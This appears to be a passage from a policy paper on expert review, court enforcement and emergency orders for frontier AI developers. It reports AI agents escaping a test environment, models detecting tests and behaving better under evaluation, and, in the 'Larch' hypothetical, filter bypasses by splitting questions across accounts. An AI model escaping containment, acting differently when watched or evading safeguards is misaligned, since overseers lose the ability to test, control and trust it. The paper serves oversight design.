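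In the Care Quality Commission's figures from the late 2010s, the appointed doctors changed the treatment plan in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The tribunal has typically ended detention in around one hearing in ten. This difference doesn't show that the doctors are the better check, because a doctor can lower a dose or remove one drug, while the tribunal mostly has to choose between release and continued detention. The tribunal's rate also leaves out the many patients whom hospitals release after they apply but before their hearing.

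The appointed doctors in England changed far more plans than the colleagues in the Latin American caesarean trial, who nearly always agreed. One possible reason is that an outside body chooses the English doctors. Another is that a drug plan has more parts to adjust than a decision to operate.

Oversight of AI developers could follow the English system, with specialists approving technical matters in advance, such as whether a containment system works, and a tribunal that includes a specialist deciding disputes about rights and duties. The tribunal could hear a developer's complaint that reviewers had unfairly blocked a release, or a regulator's complaint that a developer had withheld evidence from the reviewers.

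### A duty to consult that a court can enforce

No American law now requires an AI developer to consult outside experts before a release. If Congress or a state imposed this duty, a judge could enforce most of it by asking five questions.

1. Did the decision meet the trigger?
2. Did the developer refer it before acting, and wait as long as the law required?
3. Did the reviewers receive all the evidence they were entitled to?
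4. Did the developer answer each serious objection?
5. Does the evidence in the file support the answers?

A judge can settle the middle three questions mainly from dates and documents. The judge may need expert evidence on the trigger if it depends on a measured capability, which is a reason to make the trigger as concrete as possible. The last question is the most scientific, but it is still narrower than whether the release was safe.

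Suppose reviewers find that a model gave dangerous biological advice in 12 of 50 trials. The developer releases it anyway and explains that a filter will block such answers. A judge can review that explanation without deciding whether 12 is too many. If the record shows that nobody ran the filter on those 12 answers, the judge can reject the explanation and order the developer to withdraw the model until it has done the test and gone back to the reviewers. If the filter blocked all 12, the judge should uphold the release, even if the reviewers would still have preferred to wait.

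British nuclear operators already have to give their regulator reasons for rejecting advice, but their duty ends once they have explained. Allowing lawsuits would add a penalty for bad reasons. The legislature would have to decide who can sue. An attorney general is the obvious choice, and the reviewers should probably be able to sue too, because they would be the first to know that the developer had withheld a file or ignored an objection.

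A weaker version could start in California without a new law. If a large developer wrote a duty to consult into its safety framework, the attorney general could enforce that duty through SB 53's penalties. OpenAI could go further and agree to a referral procedure in a court order settling California's suit against it.

A drawback of court enforcement is that developers would write their explanations with lawyers, and might produce hundreds of careful pages that conceal the real reason for a decision. The judge's fifth question helps, since evidence is harder to invent than reasons. The procedure would also have to be much faster than in the air pollution cases, because an order to reconsider a release does little good four years later.

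The legislature would also have to decide how much weight the reviewers' opinion should carry when a victim sues. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable and so discourage useful activity, and that firms which meet safety standards set in advance should face smaller penalties or, in some situations, none. Under Connecticut's pilot, certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. The same approach seems right for referrals. Following the reviewers' advice is some evidence that a developer took care, but the reviewers may have missed something, and complete immunity would remove the threat of liability that keeps the developer looking for problems itself. A developer that misled its reviewers should get no credit.

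### Emergency orders with a quick hearing

All of this assumes there is time for a referral. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a procedure for when there isn't. Senior federal officials, in offices named by statute and with technical advisers, could halt a frontier model's development, internal deployment or release. They could also order particular safeguards or recall a model already in use.

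An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during the court's expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". Either side could then appeal.

The government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days without a judge ruling on it. Under ARI's plan, it would have ended after three days unless officials had gone to court with evidence. Anthropic would have had a hearing without having to sue the officials its next release depended on.

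Under the plan, government examiners would also check each developer's models and safety practices continuously, and would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that the existing rules didn't cover. Officials could base an emergency order on that report. The judge could then test a specialist's written finding, as in the air pollution cases, but within days.

The standard of evidence needs more work. "Substantial evidence" is a fairly low bar in American law, roughly what a reasonable person would accept as enough. But "imminent severe harm", like the test for an ordinary injunction, could exclude a small chance of a catastrophe. A statute could instead require substantial evidence of an imminent and serious risk, and require the judge to weigh how severe and how reversible the harm would be.

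The fixed period also favours the developer, because the order ends if the court is slow. This is a sensible protection against officials who want to stall a company, but it would be a mistake when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the effects of even a one-day lapse could be permanent. ARI's procedure also starts only when an official chooses to act. If the examiners reported a danger and the official did nothing, no court would hear about it unless the law also let the examiners ask for an order themselves.

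## How frontier AI developers differ from other regulated firms

Expert review developed around products that change slowly, such as reactors, drugs and aircraft. Frontier AI models change much faster, can do harm before anyone outside the company uses them, and sometimes detect when they are being tested. Most of these differences favour expert referral over lawsuits, but a procedure copied unchanged from another industry would often fail.

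### Knowledge and computing power inside the companies

Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The US government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own talent.

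Drug companies, like AI developers, know their products better than anyone else. But the FDA can influence how a drug company runs a trial and then reanalyse the patient data on ordinary computers. Reviewers who wanted to repeat a test involving a thousand AI agents would need a large amount of specialised hardware, which they would probably have to borrow from the developer.

Referring a decision to independent experts has an advantage over litigation because the experts can question the developer's staff while the decision is still open. A rule requiring referral would have to guarantee the reviewers computing power as well as access. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from companies it works with. A company that sets the size of the credit also limits how much METR can test. A law could fix the amount of computing power in advance and let the reviewers choose the tests.

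### No settled test of safety

An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds, but AI has no equivalent test. Khan, who analyses OpenAI's proposed federal law, finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and no settled method even for the risks of hacking or biological weapons. The law would have a government agency develop the methods later, together with the companies it would evaluate.

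Even scoring a test can depend on judgement. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer, but one that looks like a technical detail. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% if refusals count as failures, so the choice could decide whether the model crosses a threshold.

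Experts are better placed than judges to spot such choices. A court in a negligence case would look for an accepted standard of care and might not find one. But experts can't say how much risk the public should accept, and Martino Lena warns that outside evaluators still grade against standards the developers set. The proposed remedy is for the regulator to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements. In a referral, the developer could state its choice at each point and show how the result would change under the main alternative.

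### Months or less between models

Anthropic had Mythos 5 on the market in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 by early September and Mythos 5.2 by early November. The FDA aims to finish an ordinary review of a new drug in about a year, and a new airliner commonly takes five years or more to certify. A year-long review of Mythos 5 would still have been underway when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Courts are even slower than audits, so expert referral has an advantage over them, but only if most changes don't need a full review.

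Drug makers already work under a graduated system. They need the FDA's approval before making a major manufacturing change, can make many moderate changes 30 days after notifying the agency, and list minor ones in an annual report. An AI developer could likewise refer any large gain in capability or weakening of a safeguard to independent experts, give a week's notice of moderate changes, and list the rest. The regulator would have to define the categories, because developers would otherwise classify changes in ways that avoid review.

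A short review deadline is, on its own, a poor way to handle the speed of AI development. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would have to evaluate a model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators ran late. Khan observes that the requirement would then be only as strong as the agency's staffing. The evaluators also couldn't block a release, even if they finished on time.

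### Danger before release

A review at public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in the incident. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Older industries face legal checks on early testing and startup. A drug company must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people. Test pilots must keep experimental aircraft away from crowded areas, and a reactor operator needs permission before loading fuel. American law requires nothing comparable before an AI developer runs a hacking test with a thousand agents.

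Outsiders can't sue an AI developer over a test they don't know about, which is a strong reason to refer tests to independent reviewers. The reviewers should examine the test environment before the run starts, including its isolation, monitoring, and who will answer an alert at night. One review could cover many runs and lapse when the environment changes. OpenAI writes internal safety cases for research that involves agents, so much of the paperwork for a review already exists.

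### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but few companies could pay for such a loss.

Nuclear operators, like frontier AI developers, can cause more harm than they can pay for. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then roughly $190 billion, and the plant's operator survived only with public money. The United States licenses reactors in advance and caps the industry's combined liability for an accident at about $16 billion. Shavell's argument about ability to pay would suggest that the main safeguard in such cases has to be prior review rather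 than lawsuits. A referral rule could impose a standstill if a decision's plausible worst-case loss exceeded the developer's insurance and available assets. The estimate would be rough, but it only has to be accurate enough to distinguish a $1 billion loss from a $100 billion one.

### Very few companies

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Five companies will produce few lawsuits and will probably settle many of them, which slows the growth of case law. Other regulated industries can also be concentrated. Boeing and Airbus, for example, make most large airliners.

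There are few frontier AI developers, which makes expert review easier to organise. The American nuclear regulator has traditionally stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. With a team of 20, a government could similarly station four at each of five AI developers. Khan thinks government assessment might be faster and more independent at this scale than a new private market. The inspectors could become too friendly with the staff they see every day, so the regulator would need to limit how long each one stays.

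### Secrets that are themselves dangerous

Disclosing most of a drug company's secrets would help its competitors but wouldn't endanger the public. A report on an AI model may describe how to defeat the model's safeguards, so it is more like a nuclear plant's security plan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts such plans to people who have passed a background check and have a need to know.

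Courts can seal documents, but secrecy sometimes stops them from deciding a case. In 2011 the US Supreme Court declined to decide part of a dispute between the Pentagon and two contractors over a cancelled stealth aircraft, because a trial would have exposed military secrets. Reviewers with security clearance can examine such evidence, which is a reason to refer cases to them.

Developers might also use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings. Khan objects that OpenAI's proposal allows redactions on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. The regulator should see the full report anyway, and it could appoint someone to rule on disputed redactions.

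### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a turbine, an AI model may behave better when it is being tested. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. American researchers helped expose the software by measuring exhaust on the road.

AI models can guess that they are being tested without anyone programming them to. The agent that escaped OpenAI's network in September had guessed that its question came from a known benchmark. Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals such guesses, but OpenAI reported that this had become harder and less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard, according to Martino Lena.

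Reviewers who rely on tests before a release may be misled, because a model may behave better in tests than in real use. A court can examine how the model behaved in real use, but only after somebody has been hurt. The reviewers' approval should therefore be provisional. A developer could first release a model to a limited group, let the reviewers examine records of real use after 30 days, and widen access only if the model behaved as it had in testing. This doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights, because it can't control who uses them afterwards.

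### Rivals who gain from a delay

A drug company waiting for FDA approval usually has a patent, and US law can restore up to five years of patent life lost to trials and review. An AI developer has no such protection. If reviewers hold its model for two months, a rival can launch a similar one and take its customers. Aircraft makers also face this pressure. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus had started winning orders with a more efficient plane.

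This difference favours courts the most, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't delay a careful company. A referral procedure can reduce the disadvantage of delay by binding every frontier developer to the same timetable and keeping pending referrals confidential. Developers could also agree to wait for one another, but competition law makes that risky.

### The antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for companies to coordinate on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI advances. Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

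*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what their complaint calls "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

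The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies made an agreement. Three executives who publicly agree with a rival's essay may each have reached that view independently, so this evidence looks weak on its own. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The plaintiffs will presumably want to know what the companies discussed.

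An agreement's legality depends heavily on how the court classifies it. American courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whether or not it did any good. For other kinds of cooperation, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a promise to slow development together could be classified as a bare agreement to limit output, and that a safety motive would probably not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because, they argued, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

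The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

A review body shared by competitors carries the least antitrust risk if it gives information and leaves each company to decide alone. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats joint testing and sharing information about technical threats as much less risky than discussing release dates or the pace of development. A review body could therefore test every member's models by the same methods, but an agreement among members not to release anything without its approval would be far riskier.

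The body would also have to keep competitors out of its decisions. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after committee members, including a manufacturer's executive, used the society's name to question the safety of a competitor's boiler device. A reviewer who worked for one AI developer and advised against another's release could create the same problem.

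Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's acting antitrust head invited developers to bring specific concerns to him. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Guidance would help, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages.

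A statute would be more secure, because companies that obey the same legal waiting period haven't made an agreement with each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. InfoCom reports that in September, senators from both parties were also preparing a bill to let the commerce secretary subject new models to safety checks before release.

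### Objections to outside review

Some campaigners against superintelligence think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They say it makes companies look responsible and leaves outsiders to prove a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises the related worry that audits may have no power to constrain companies and that a determined company could game its risk report.

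This is a fair criticism of voluntary testing, but a referral procedure can put the burden of proof on either side. After an inconclusive test, the release goes ahead if the reviewers must find a serious danger to stop it, but not if the developer must show that the risk is acceptable. American drug law has used both approaches. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally sell a new drug after 60 days unless the government objected. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a drug works and wait for approval. Weak review can thus be a step towards strong review, although in this case the change took 24 years and followed the thalidomide disaster.

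Approval should also not shield a company from lawsuits. Amodei accepts this in a passage thezvi quotes, arguing that AI developers need both regulation and liability.

Another objection is that review delays useful products. Amodei, though he wants to slow AI down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some people will die because of delays. Customers can keep using the previous model during a review, so they lose only the improvement, but the improvement could be large if the new model finds new drugs. President Trump objects that slowing down would let China catch up. That argument is strongest against reviews of internal deployment, which delay a developer's own research as well as its sales.

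Review could also protect the largest companies from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, suspects that leading laboratories want safety rules that preserve their lead. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. Requiring review only above a set level of capability would spare firms whose models are far from the frontier, and a levy on the largest developers could pay for a newcomer's first reviews, but neither measure would remove the delay for start-ups that do need review.

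The most far-reaching objection is that all this effort is misdirected. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call society's resilience, its ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy. Much remains to be done. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American power, water and other critical systems faster than anyone can secure it.

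*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that restricting one developer gains a few months at most, because the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match a frontier model within months. It adds that governments that want more time will need ever stricter controls, including on open-weight models. The essay urges particular caution about measures that are precautionary, burden companies for other people's crimes, and bypass normal lawmaking.

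A referral procedure is precautionary, but a legislature can pass it in the normal way. The complaint about other people's crimes also doesn't apply to the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's own test. Even a standstill of a few months can be valuable, because, as the essay itself accepts, evaluation before release could give defenders time to prepare. If reviewers found that a model could break into hospital networks, the regulator could warn hospitals during the standstill.

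The objection is strongest where it concerns scarce experts. A security engineer who spends six weeks reviewing a model can't spend that time protecting a water company. This is another reason to refer only a few decisions for expert review.

### One model from trigger to decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Larch in an isolated network that reviewers approved beforehand. On day 0, Larch scores 62% on a test of practical virology, above the 50% that triggers a referral. The developer wants to give Larch to its staff and then sell access through its own servers, with a filter to block dangerous answers. The law imposes a duty to explain and a 14-day standstill. The figures are invented.

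| Step | Days | Ends on day | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies reviewers and regulator | 1 | 1 | Speed: a late test means a late trigger |
| Developer submits raw results and safety case | 5 | 6 | Secrecy: heavy redaction |
| Regulator checks the file and the reviewers' interests | 2 | 8 | Speed: no panel is ready |
| Reviewers get access | 2 | 10 | Secrecy: security clearance takes months |
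| Reviewers test Larch and interview staff | 21 | 31 | Speed: the developer keeps changing the model |
| Reviewers write their opinion | 4 | 35 | Secrecy: the findings would help attackers |
| Developer replies | 3 | 38 | Speed: the reply changes the product |
| Regulator considers whether to intervene | 14 | 52 | Both: a rival launches, or the regulator lacks the full opinion |
| Developer decides | 1 | 53 | Speed: the next model is nearly ready |

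If the reviewers had no objection, the developer could go ahead on day 36. In this case, they try 200 ways around the filter and find that nine succeed, mostly by spreading a dangerous question across several accounts. They recommend giving virology answers only to vetted laboratories.

The developer accepts the finding but rejects the recommendation. It adds a check that links related accounts, which it says is enough. During the standstill, the reviewers repeat the nine attacks and find that two still work. The regulator says it will block a general release, so on day 53 the developer releases Larch with virology answers limited to vetted laboratories.

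The most awkward problem is that when a developer responds well to a review by replacing a weak safeguard, the review becomes out of date. The reviewers tested the old filter for three weeks and the new one for a few days, and the new one may have weaknesses that none of the nine attacks would reveal. The regulator could require new attacks whenever the developer replaces a safeguard, but each round might prompt another repair. In practice, the regulator would have to accept a shorter second test and ask for records of real use later.

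Changes to Larch cause a similar problem. If the developer updates the model every week, the version under review is three updates old by the time the reviewers finish testing it. The reviewers could test a frozen copy of the day-0 version, then run a short automatic comparison with the version the developer intends to release. They would reopen the review if the difference was large.

The timetable is tight. The reviewers get 15 working days, but the deepest access that Charnock and colleagues describe lasts more than 20. Allowing time for it would push the decision to about day 60. A developer that produced a major model every two months would then need a review team almost continuously, and five such developers would need five teams.

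Secrecy would cause the most problems at the access stage. A virologist who applied for security clearance on day 8 would probably still be waiting on day 53, so the government would have to clear a standing panel in advance. The public couldn't see the nine attacks and would have to trust the regulator's judgement of the developer's reply. Pending referrals would also have to stay confidential, or rivals could work out the launch date.

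The timetable does not protect against harm before day 0. If Larch had escaped during training, only the earlier review of its isolated network could have helped.
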